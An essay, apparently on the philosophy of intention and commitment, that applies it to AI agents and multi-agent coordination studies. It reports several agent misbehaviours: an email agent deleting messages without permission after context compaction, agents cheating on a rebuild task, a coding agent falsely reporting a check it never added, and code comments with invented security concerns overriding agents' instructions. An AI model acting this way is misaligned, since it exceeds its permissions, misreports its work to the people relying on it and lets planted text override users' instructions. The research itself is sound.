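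If resoluteness is rational, the present state no longer determines the best action. When the alarm rings, the resolute traveller has the same options and desires as someone who never planned to go, yet she acts differently. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) concludes that dynamic programming, the calculation method built on Bellman's principle, would then be at best an auxiliary tool. It also asks whether anyone is psychologically capable of being resolute.

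### Could a designer build it in?

Bratman conjectured that a designer of artificial planners could build in whichever strategy works best in the long run, without justifying it to the machine. He left open whether the best strategy would include an exception for obvious cases. For offers like the billionaire's, a strategy without that exception would earn more.

In a published reply, Laura DeHelian and McClennen denied that McClennen had defended the strict view Bratman criticised. They offered an alternative that they thought also reduces the problem of rule worship, and saw nothing in Bratman's account of plans to prevent him from adopting it. Their alternative gives no reason to hold people and machines to different standards, so it wouldn't depend on separating the designer's reasoning from the machine's.

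Sarah Paul offers a reason for following through that even a reflective agent could accept. Each time someone drops a decision, she gains evidence that her decisions don't determine what she does, and so becomes less able to rely on them. In the ticket example, a traveller who has backed out of seven of her last ten trips should put b, her probability of backing out, at about 0.7 and stop buying tickets. Catching this flight therefore protects what she could gain from later trips, because it gives her evidence that she will take the trips she plans.

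Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, object to the view that a person should carry out a decision partly to protect her record of following through. Someone who decided to travel because she would enjoy the trip would then be travelling partly to protect that record. Nefsky and Tenenbaum also doubt that decisions must create new reasons to guide people. A person who follows through is acting on her own intention, since her earlier and later selves are the same agent.

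Their objection is about what it is to act on a decision, and it does not refute Paul's point about evidence. That point does not depend on deliberation taking effort, so someone who could deliberate effortlessly and could not otherwise predict her later preferences would have the same reason to protect her record. But the reason is only as strong as the later occasions are valuable, so someone taking her last trip would have no such reason.

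### What changes the standpoint of an AI agent

A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay the same while it works on a task. But its choices also depend on the text in its context, which can change. A user may issue new instructions, or the program around the model may replace a long history with a summary. The operator may hand the task to a different model, which reads the same history with different weights. The agent may also drift from its assigned goal because of what it has read and done.

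When the traveller's preferences change, it is unclear whether the earlier or the later ones should count. The matter is usually simpler for an agent with an assigned goal. If the people in charge changed the goal, the agent should pursue the new one, and otherwise the change is a fault.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of its portfolio. They then used news articles and emails to push it towards the other goal, without ever telling it to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

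Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

The agents were worse at changing course when they were supposed to. In another test, Arike and colleagues told them to make money first so that they could reduce emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of its old stocks.

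To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with a single token repeated to the same length, which caused little drift. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that drifts this way has stayed too long on a course that was meant to be temporary, rather than wavered.

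*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, none drifted noticeably in 30 steps of pressure. Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had newer models continue from its history for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, also drifted when given this history. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a second simulation, where the agent had to set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well.

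Drift can also be toward values the model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to compromise either. Violations tended to increase as the history grew. Comments in the code were enough pressure, so someone with access to the files could override an agent's instructions by inventing a security concern.

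### What summaries leave out

When a history approaches the limit of what a model can read, most agent programs have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied what these summaries omit. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, deriving their version from it, or using the internet. Only the first message stated these rules.

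On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. The losses accumulated because each summary built on the previous one, and they occurred even though the summary prompt asked the model to keep the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

Yet Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well when they had to summarise often as when they rarely did. They could recover their goal and their progress by reading their own files, but the rules existed nowhere else. (The lost rules don't explain why agents started to cheat, because those that cheated had begun before the first summary.)

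Salle and colleagues found the same difference in 269 instructions they extracted from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had dropped the restriction.

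This agent may have deliberated well about the task as the summary described it, but thinking for longer would not have recovered an instruction that was no longer in the text. More thinking can help when the goal is still in the text. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in an agent's instructions after 15 steps, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version that reasons before acting usually switched to the new one.

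### A stored plan or a stored goal?

If the agent fails because it forgets its goal, it may be enough to store the goal, including any restrictions, and let the agent work out its steps afresh. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this. A small model read each of the user's messages and copied any restrictions into a separate list that contained no plan. The program attached this list to every summary. The list preserved between 90% and 95% of the restrictions, whereas the summaries alone had kept between 1% and 12%. Compliance in a test with two possible answers rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

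Consistent with this, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long conversations levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

With this remedy, the program restores the agent's original standpoint, and the agent can then deliberate again as freely as it likes. The agent does not arrange incentives for its later self, as in sophisticated choice, or resist its current preferences, as in resolute choice.

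But a stored goal doesn't always suffice. When Wang and colleagues repeated the restriction to the email agent straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In the investment simulation, the goal was in the agent's instructions throughout. Several models that took over a history that had drifted from the goal identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

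Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini went from imperfect to consistent adherence when the instructions spelled out that the agent had to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. The added instruction states a step that the goal already implied, so it is a small piece of a plan.

Whole plans have had mixed results. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by four models to solve programming problems, with eight variations of the plan. A standard plan helped the agents solve more problems, and periodic reminders of it helped further, but a poor plan was worse than none. This fits better with the idea that a good plan gives the agent information about how to do the task than with the idea that plans help mainly by keeping agents on course, since in that case even a poor plan should be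 of some use.

How closely an agent follows its plan is also a poor measure of success unless the plan is still right. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore counts only the steps that the task still needs, so skipping a step that has become unnecessary does not count against the agent.

For the failures in these experiments, then, a stored goal with its restrictions does most of what a commitment would do, and a few explicit steps help when an agent fails to see what the goal requires. Storing more than that can make the agent harder to redirect when the people in charge change their minds. They can replace the goal by editing a line of text, but the record of the agent pursuing the old goal stays in its context, and some models keep imitating it.

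## Coordinating with people and other agents who need to know what you will do

Other people also have to plan around what an agent will do later, and they usually know less about its reasons than it does. In Bratman's lunch example, people are more willing to make an appointment with someone who doesn't readily cancel, and they take more trouble to keep it. Bratman concludes that this puts social pressure on people to have stable intentions.

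Suppose the traveller arranges to have lunch with a friend who has to cross town to get there. The lunch is worth 30 to each of them, and the trip costs the friend 18 in time and effort. Where q is the chance that she cancels after he has set out, he expects

30(1 − q) − 18 = 12 − 30q,

so he should agree only if q is below 0.4. The effort she spends on deliberating doesn't appear in this formula. If anything, a traveller who can reconsider lunch in a millisecond is harder to rely on than one who needs an hour, because she will look into every alternative that comes up.

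### Being predictable and being committed

The friend needs q to be low, and commitment is only one way to keep it low. If he knows that nothing better than lunch is likely to come up, he can count on her even if she reconsiders every minute. Commitment also doesn't help him unless he can predict what it will lead her to do. If she has firmly decided on a restaurant but hasn't told him which, he still doesn't know where to go.

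Prediction is enough for coordination when the other person knows the facts that determine the agent's best choice, and that choice doesn't depend on what the other person does. Suppose the husband meeting the Sunday flight knows that his wife has a non-refundable ticket and has to be at work on Monday. He can set out for the airport without asking whether she has formed an intention, because she will fly home whether or not he meets her.

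### Two places to meet

Roy describes a game in which two people have agreed to meet but have forgotten where. Each can go to the cinema or the restaurant, and neither minds which, as long as both choose the same one. Neither can work out the best choice without knowing what the other will do.

Suppose the traveller and her friend can try again to meet every few minutes. She starts at the cinema and he starts at the restaurant, and each then goes where the other has just been. If they keep doing this, they will swap places forever. Each is already making the best reply to the other's last choice, so working out that reply faster or more accurately doesn't help. If she stays at the cinema while he moves, they meet at the next step.

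They also fail to meet if both of them stay put. So commitment helps here only because it makes the two behave differently, and chance can do the same. If each of them moves with probability s, they meet at the next step when exactly one of them moves, which has probability

2s(1 − s).

The chance that the two meet on a given step is zero if both always move or both always stay. It is highest, at one half, when each tosses a coin to decide whether to move, and they then meet after two steps on average.

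Even when one option is plainly better for everyone, theorists have found it hard to explain why ideal agents would choose it. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Roy reports that people overwhelmingly choose High in experiments. Yet High is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player's best choice depends on the same kind of expectation.

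Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, argues that even an agent with no cognitive limits can gain from an intention when coordinating with someone else. If she intends to choose High and her partner foresees this, he does best by choosing High too, which gives her a good reason to carry out her intention. Roy reaches a similar result for players who aim at the best outcome they can reasonably expect and know enough about each other's intentions. But if two meeting places are equally good, the same principle allows one player to aim for the cinema and the other for the restaurant.

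In Weirich's argument, an agent's partner chooses High because he foresees that she will choose it too. He would do the same if he predicted her choice from her habits or her program, so the argument shows the value of being predictable more clearly than the value of having intentions.

### Meeting without a standing commitment

A shared rule, such as "go to whichever place comes first in the alphabet", would also bring the two people together, and they could apply it afresh each time without storing a decision. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested rules and messages on a classic computing problem. Five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

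Hasan and BusiReddyGari had five copies of the same language model act simultaneously without talking to each other. The copies deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, so GPT-5.2 may have been no worse than the random agents.

| Condition | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| No messages, no rule | 90% |
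| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Rule: even-numbered agents reach right first, odd-numbered agents left | 0% |

Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that one round is too few for the agents to settle on different roles. With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76% of the time. They only had to keep to what they said until their next action, a much shorter commitment than a plan for Sunday.

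Two people can also meet at a place that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. Asked to pick the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, many people choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave language models similar questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched each other's answers at least as well as people did. But when the instructions were to guess or match a partner's answer, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, some of which depended on cultural associations.

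When Aharon and colleagues raised the reasoning level of gpt-oss-120b, it coordinated no better and sometimes worse. It often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, even though the order of the list varied from run to run. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their coordination to human level or above.

Agents that reason identically can coordinate without a rule or a message, provided they all have to give the same answer. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated teams of two to six robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. Each robot had its own copy of the same language model. The copies ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. Whenever robots wanted the same goal, each copy separately named the robot that should have it.

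Across seven models and 8,511 conflicts, the copies agreed at the first attempt 61% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Sinishaw and colleagues compared this with a fixed rule from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Meriaux and colleagues, 2025), which gives the contested goal to the lowest-numbered robot. The rule never produces disagreement, but it ignores distances. Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The rule sends robot 1 to G and leaves H to robot 2, so the team needs 8 steps. If both copies name robot 2 for G, the team needs 5. With every model, the teams that named a robot finished 0.3 to 2.8 steps sooner on average than those that used the rule.

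The fork experiment went badly because it required identical agents in equivalent positions to do different things, and such agents tend to do the same thing. Sinishaw and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each copy which robot should have the goal, a question all the copies could answer the same way.

### When the freedom to reconsider is a disadvantage

In the meeting game, once the traveller has said "cinema" and her friend believes her, she has every reason to go there. But in the lunch case, she may gain by breaking her word. Suppose that on half of all days, after her friend has set out, she gets an offer worth 40. The table lists her average gain first, then his.

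| | He agrees to lunch | He declines |
|---|---|---|
| She never cancels | 30, 12 | 20, 0 |
| She takes any better offer | 35, −3 | 20, 0 |

Whatever he does, she gains at least as much by taking better offers as by never cancelling. But if he knows which kind of person she is, he agrees to lunch only if she never cancels. Being free to reconsider therefore leaves her with 20 instead of the 30 she would get if she never cancelled.

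None of these figures includes any effort spent on thinking, so this reason for commitment survives free deliberation. Bratman thinks his exception for obvious cases would seldom apply when friends have planned to meet, but it would apply more often to an agent that can always check. (The table leaves out any concern for her friend. If his wasted trip bothered her by more than 10, she would turn up anyway.)

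If they have lunch regularly, she may keep her appointments without being committed to them. Cancelling gains her 10 today, but if he then stops agreeing to lunch, she loses 10 on each later occasion. If δ is the chance, each time, that there will be another lunch, she can expect δ/(1 − δ) more of them. When δ is above one half, that is more than one lunch, so she does better to turn up, however often she recalculates. The argument fails if both know which lunch will be the last. She would take a better offer that day, so he would decline. Keeping the appointment before it would then not secure her another lunch, so she would take a better offer that day too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier lunch.

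A deposit works even for a single lunch. If she would lose 11 by cancelling, the offer of 40 is worth only 29 to her, so she keeps the appointment. The switching cost replaces the intention, and her friend can rely on it without knowing anything about her character.

An intention never to cancel is enough only if he knows about it. If she has one but he expects her to cancel, he declines and she gets 20. Telling him may not convince him, because she would do best, with 35, if he believed in a commitment she didn't have. Weirich suggests that others may know of an intention from an announcement or from the agent's character. With a software agent, others might instead check its past record or inspect a part of its program that blocks cancellations.

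Others also need to know that the agent would carry out the intention. Weirich holds that someone can rationally adopt a plan to retaliate if attacked, because the plan may deter attackers, but that she would act irrationally if she retaliated when it brought no benefit. An attacker who expects her to act rationally in this sense has little reason to fear the plan. It deters him only if he believes that she would retaliate even without any benefit, or that something outside her control would carry out the plan.

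### Intentions in equilibrium

The friend's decision depends on the traveller's intentions, which may in turn depend on the friend's. *Intentions in Equilibrium* (Grant, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2010) presents a formal model of agents that choose their intentions based on one another's, without sharing a goal. In its opening example, Bob decides to watch football at home, so his wife Alice, who dislikes football, decides to go out and see friends.

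Each agent in the model has beliefs, desires and a set of recipes. A recipe pairs an action with the result that the agent expects from it, and an intention is a recipe that the agent has chosen. The benefit to an agent is

value of its desires that everyone's intentions would satisfy − cost of its own actions,

where the agent's own beliefs determine which intentions would succeed. A set of intentions is stable if no agent could increase its benefit by changing its own intentions while the others kept theirs. Grant and colleagues prove that stable intentions correspond to a Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic term for a situation in which no player gains by changing course alone.

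Suppose Alice and Bob both want to park near their office, where there are two spaces. Parking in the easier space is worth 90 to each of them, and parking in the other is worth 75. If they ignore each other, both intend to take the easier one. There are two stable arrangements, with Alice in the easier space and Bob in the other, or the reverse. Because the easier space is worth more, each benefits from being the one known to have settled on it.

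Once two agents have a stable arrangement, neither needs to resist reconsidering it, because each would reach the same conclusion again. But sometimes no arrangement is stable. For example, Alice wants to go to the pub unless Bob will be there, and Bob wants to go only if Alice will. If Alice plans to go, Bob does too. She then decides to stay at home, so he does the same, and she wants to go again. If Bob could commit himself to staying at home, Alice could go without him being there, though he would then wish he could join her.

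In the model, predictions can also fail when people have different beliefs. Bob is ill, and his employer, Alice, wants to take a holiday if he can staff the office. He can take an antibiotic, which works, or a cheaper homeopathic medicine, which doesn't. Bob believes both work. If Alice predicts his choice from her own beliefs, she expects him to take the antibiotic and goes on holiday. He takes the homeopathic medicine instead and stays ill, so the office closes. She could have avoided this by asking him what he intended to take, even if he were free to change his mind.

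Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether intentions are stable is computationally hard in general, so deliberation that took no time or computation would help agents find stable arrangements. But it wouldn't settle which of the two ways of parking to use, make a stable arrangement possible in the pub example, or let Alice know what Bob believes.

### Promises between coding agents

Teams of coding agents face similar problems when they change the same program. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of a program and could send messages to its partner. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

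Messages reduced clashes between edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the edits clashed in 29% of cases, compared with 52% otherwise. Pairs that planned early had fewer clashes at nearly every level of difficulty, but they may also have been better at coordinating in other ways.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42%, an agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner wouldn't carry it out. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised or made a promise that its partner couldn't check. One agent, for example, promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner relied on the report because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents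 paste in the relevant code so that their partners have something to verify.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared more ways of dividing the work. In the contradictory tasks, two requests require conflicting changes to the same code, although a joint solution exists. In the complementary tasks, two new pieces of code have to fit together. The table shows the success rates of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 across 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

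| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| One agent assigns the tasks to two others | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents take one turn each | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents take two turns each | 50% | 80% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents work at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents work at once and can send messages | 20% | 63% |
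| As above, and each also knows the other's task | 56% | 83% |

As with staying at the cinema, taking turns works because the second agent can fit its code around what the first has already written. Giving each agent a second turn cost considerably more and brought no clear gain. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of handovers. Both requests succeeded in 26% of those cases, compared with 55% of the others. Agents that could see who had made earlier edits overwrote them more often, apparently because they mistook the edits for failed attempts at their own task.

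Messages helped little when agents worked at the same time. The agents read only about a fifth of the messages before they started editing, and never read about a third. In 59% of conversations about contradictory tasks, they reached a concrete agreement, but they could still fail. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code. These agents often tried to do what they had agreed to, so a firmer commitment would not have helped them.

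Agents that knew each other's tasks usually agreed which of them would handle the disputed code. Runs in which they did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. (Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so the results don't indicate how often such clashes occur in ordinary work.)

### When a central plan does not help

An agent that assigned the tasks did much better than two agents working at the same time without knowing about each other, but no better than one agent doing everything. With six combinations of other models and agent programs, the assigning agent did worse on average than the lone agent, by 46% to 60% on contradictory tasks and 59% to 72% on complementary ones.

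The value of central coordination also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the share of the budget that coordination used, so cheaper computation might reduce the loss.

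A central planner may also lack information or discussion that a team would have. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found that giving one agent everybody's observations usually improved results, but lowered them for GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini when the task was to allocate work. The researchers attribute these drops to the single agent missing the benefit of talking the decision through.

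*DynaHMRC* (2026) compared a central planner with a team of robots that each planned from their own point of view and coordinated only occasionally. The team generally did better than the central planner. The central planner worked from a summary of the whole team's situation, which could lead it to repeat impossible actions, give two robots the same job, assign a robot work its body couldn't do, or react late when the goal changed.

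## Whether long activities need intentions even when deliberation is free

Having an intention can save effort, break ties and reassure a friend, but an agent can often get these benefits in other ways. Some philosophers think that intentions also matter apart from these benefits. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, argues that without intentions an agent couldn't engage in certain long activities at all.

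### Sugar gradients and arches

Ferrero imagines an agent that behaves like a bacterium in a sugar solution, always moving to the nearby spot where the sugar is most concentrated. It gets steadily closer to the source of the sugar as a side effect of many separate moves, without trying to reach it. A driver choosing between two highways to the same city does a little more, because she compares the two whole journeys at the junction. After that she only has to stay in her lane and follow the traffic.

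The stages of building an arch have to fit together. A bacterium that stops halfway to sugar is still halfway there, but an arch can collapse if the builder stops before placing the keystone.

Ferrero calls activities of the second kind temporally unified. They meet two conditions:

- Each step depends on steps throughout the activity, and not only on those just before and after it.
- At each moment, the agent takes the step that the whole activity requires, because she understands the whole and still thinks it worthwhile.

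The second condition rules out activities that an agent completes only by tricking or forcing her later self, but it allows detailed plans. An ideal agent like Roy's, that settles everything at the outset, could still engage in a unified activity if it used its plan as a record of thinking it still agreed with rather than following it blindly.

Ferrero's main example is conversation. Each remark has to fit what the speakers have already said and what they are trying to work out. If twelve people each recited one sentence of a paragraph, none of them would be reasoning through the paragraph. Whoever wrote it did the reasoning earlier. Someone who reads a lecture aloud is like the driver on the highway, since she only has to follow the page.

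### How an arch can become a gradient

An observer might not be able to tell the two kinds of activity apart. Suppose an arch takes five stones, the finished arch is worth 100, and each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9. With n stones still to place, the Bellman equation gives the unfinished arch a value of

100 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹,

which rises from about 66 before the first stone to 100 before the last.

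An agent with these values in a table could build the arch by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value, much as the bacterium follows the sugar, and it would need no idea of an arch. A second agent might recalculate the values before laying each stone by simulating the rest of the construction. Both would lay the same stones in the same order, but only the second would be considering the whole arch as it acted.

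If a stone cracked, the first agent would not know what to do unless its table happened to cover broken stones. The second could simulate other arrangements of the stones it had left.

Neither agent needs a commitment to finish the arch, because the value of continuing rises with every stone.

Free deliberation even makes it easier to choose each step of a long activity in light of the whole. A novelist can't keep an entire book in mind while she writes a sentence, but a frictionless deliberator could review all of it before writing each word.

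Ferrero sees a problem for sophisticated agents, who choose by looking only at what they can still affect. Such an agent may see her activity as a unified whole from now on, but a moment later that whole starts from a new present and leaves out the steps she has just taken. This matters less if the agent's state includes those steps and she cares how the next one fits them. A coding agent such as Codex CLI gets the whole history of its task with each query. It is harder to say whether an agent that uses its history this way also sees the earlier steps as part of what it is doing now.

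### What the agent has to believe

A person who starts a long activity relies on herself to continue it. In his later paper on diachronic constraints, Ferrero turns this into a requirement, R1. If an agent intends to carry out a unified activity, she must believe that she will go on appreciating and approving of it, of her own accord, until it is complete. (The belief may assume that she keeps the ability and the opportunity to continue.)

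R1 applies even to frictionless deliberators, who needn't settle anything in advance but still have to carry out long activities step by step. A writer who expects to lose all interest by chapter three can't rationally intend to write a twelve-chapter book. She can satisfy R1 by giving up that intention, and might then intend to write only two chapters, or to arrange things so that she is forced to write the rest.

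The traveller who hires a driver to get her out of bed has chosen an arrangement of this kind. She doesn't expect to approve of the trip when the alarm rings. Under a strict reading of R1, she can therefore intend to make sure she travels, but can't intend the trip as a unified activity.

Ferrero treats the strict standard as an ideal for ordinary people to approximate. A novelist may need reminders, write some pages out of habit or leave the book alone for a month, and still be engaged in writing it. But she isn't engaged in a unified activity if she makes progress mostly by using devices to overcome her own later resistance.

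R1 concerns what an agent intends and believes at one time, so it doesn't require her to keep her intention. If a writer sincerely expects to finish her book but finds good reason the next day to drop it, she hasn't violated R1 on either day. Frictionless deliberators with stable concerns can easily satisfy R1, because they can see why the book is worth writing and foresee that they will still think so.

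### Intentions as self-knowledge

J. David Velleman gives intentions a different role. Holton explains in *Velleman on Intention* that, for Velleman, an intention is a belief that makes itself true. Suppose the traveller believes that she will take a cab to the airport. If she took the bus, she would have been wrong about herself. People want to know what they are doing, so the belief gives her an extra motive to take the cab. This motive only affects her choice between actions that she already had enough reason to take.

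Even if deliberation were free, intentions would still help some agents know what they will do. When one option is clearly best, a perfect deliberator can predict its choice from its reasons. When two options are equally good, such as a cab and a bus, it can't, but it could know its choice by forming an intention, if an intention is a belief that makes itself true. This helps only an agent that wants to know what it will do, and an agent could deliberate perfectly without wanting to know.

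Velleman regards the will as a by-product of curiosity and self-awareness, not as something that exists to serve a purpose. He thinks curiosity and self-awareness have more general uses, but *Velleman's spandrel* objects that he doesn't explain what those uses are.

Ferrero instead objects that Velleman's account applies equally well to activities that merely accumulate. An agent moving up a sugar gradient could believe that it was about to move left, want to be right about this, and so move left. Velleman adds that people understand their actions by fitting them into stories, and stories suit activities like building an arch. But a simpler agent could make sense of its actions just by noting that it was nearing the sugar. So the desire for self-knowledge doesn't explain why an agent's activities would have the structure of an arch.

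### Could the agent get the same result more simply?

On an instrumentalist view, the capacity to plan is valuable because it helps agents satisfy preferences they would have anyway. McClennen's resolute agent, for example, saves the $50 that a sophisticated traveller pays for a driver, but takes the same trip. Similarly, if following a table of values produces the same arch, an instrumentalist can say that acting in view of the whole is just one way of building it.

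Ferrero concedes that simpler methods are often good enough and that people gladly use them when they are. Animals also do a great deal without planning. According to one hypothesis, salmon find their way home by remembering the sequence of smells on their outward journey and following it in reverse.

But Ferrero thinks that some goals can't be separated from the activity of pursuing them. People value conversations, friendships and making music partly for how they unfold, so another way of producing the same result would leave out some of what they wanted. Someone who wants to talk a problem over with a friend won't be satisfied if the friend reads out a script, even a very good one. He also argues that cathedrals and mathematical proofs depend on this capacity, because people who lacked it couldn't conceive of such projects.

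The argument about conversation is the more convincing of the two. Even if only a planner could think of a cathedral, the planner could leave the building to agents that followed a table. A client who wants only the cathedral has no reason to mind, as long as the table covers whatever goes wrong. So Ferrero's view gives an agent a practical reason to have intentions only if the agent cares about taking part in such activities. He also thinks the capacity has drawbacks, since it exposes people to crushed hopes and failures that simpler organisms don't face.

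### Planning as simulation

A criticism from reinforcement learning concerns how agents form plans. On Bratman's account, the traveller first decides to fly on Sunday, which ends her deliberation about when to leave, and then works out how to get to the airport. David Barack and Daniel Burnston reject this order in an abstract in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts*. They define planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions.

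Suppose the Sunday flight is worth 100 to the traveller but the only ride to it costs her 60, while the Monday flight is worth 80 and the ride costs 20. If she simulates both trips from start to finish, she gets 40 for Sunday and 60 for Monday. She therefore chooses the Monday flight and its ride together, rather than settling on an end first and then looking for means. The simulation is the deliberation, so Barack and Burnston conclude that an intention can at best arise at the same time as the plan.

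Barack and Burnston's evidence comes from tasks in which a first choice affects what a person can choose next. Suppose lever A leads to room X 80% of the time and to room Y otherwise, while lever B does the reverse. If X offers 10 points and Y offers 5, A is worth 9 points on average and B is worth 6. If the reward in Y then rises to 15, A is worth 11 and B is worth 14. An agent that simulates both stages will switch to B as soon as it learns of the new reward, even if B has always yielded fewer points. They report that people's choices in such tasks are often sensitive in this way to later rewards and the chances of reaching them.

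This is good evidence that people can consider means and ends together when they make a decision, but it doesn't show what they do with the decision afterwards. After planning by simulation and choosing Monday, the traveller can run the simulation again on Saturday or treat the matter as settled. Barack and Burnston use Sutton and colleagues' options to explain how people group small movements into larger actions. Options leave the same question open, because an agent that has chosen one can either finish it or interrupt it.

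The criticism also fits some agents better than others. A person who can't simulate every detail on Wednesday may choose a flight after a rough guess about rides, then on Thursday treat the flight as fixed and compare rides, which is close to the order Bratman describes. The easier simulation becomes, the less often an agent has to plan piecemeal.

### Doing the unpleasant thing on Monday

In *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), Thor Grünbaum argues that reinforcement-learning models fail to explain commitment to later action. His example is an unpleasant task that someone has to do between Monday and Thursday. The longer she waits, the more likely something will prevent her from doing it. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it, even though postponing it would be easy. Grünbaum considers several ways of explaining this as a series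 of immediate choices, including the growing risk of delay, and finds none satisfactory.

For an agent with stable preferences, however, the risk alone may explain why she doesn't postpone a task. Suppose that failing to do the task would lose her 100 points, that waiting from Monday until Tuesday adds 5 percentage points to the chance of failure, and that a day's postponement is worth 3 points to her. Waiting loses 5 points on average and gains 3, so she does the task on Monday without needing any commitment. If postponing were worth 8 points, she would wait, and a commitment to act on Monday would make her worse off. The commitment would help her only if the 8 points reflected a passing temptation, like the traveller's when the alarm rings.

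Grünbaum adds an argument about memory in *Memory and Commitment to Do*. Someone who stops for lunch while assembling a wardrobe can resume afterwards without deciding again whether to assemble it. He thinks she must have retained the commitment itself, because a record of it would only give her something new to think about. He compares an agent with only records to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. When Shelby reads an instruction to kill someone, he can't tell whether it is his own plan, something he has already done, or an order meant for somebody else.

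Shelby lacks information as well as commitment. A frictionless deliberator with full information could return from lunch, instantly reconsider the whole project and pick up the next panel.

### Two senses of intending

An agent who reconsidered like this would still be assembling a wardrobe throughout, and in one sense that is enough for her to intend to assemble it. She attaches each panel because of its place in the finished wardrobe, and she expects to go on thinking the wardrobe worth finishing. In another sense, intending something means having settled a question in advance. A traveller who decides on Wednesday to fly on Sunday has done this, even if she does nothing more about the flight for days.

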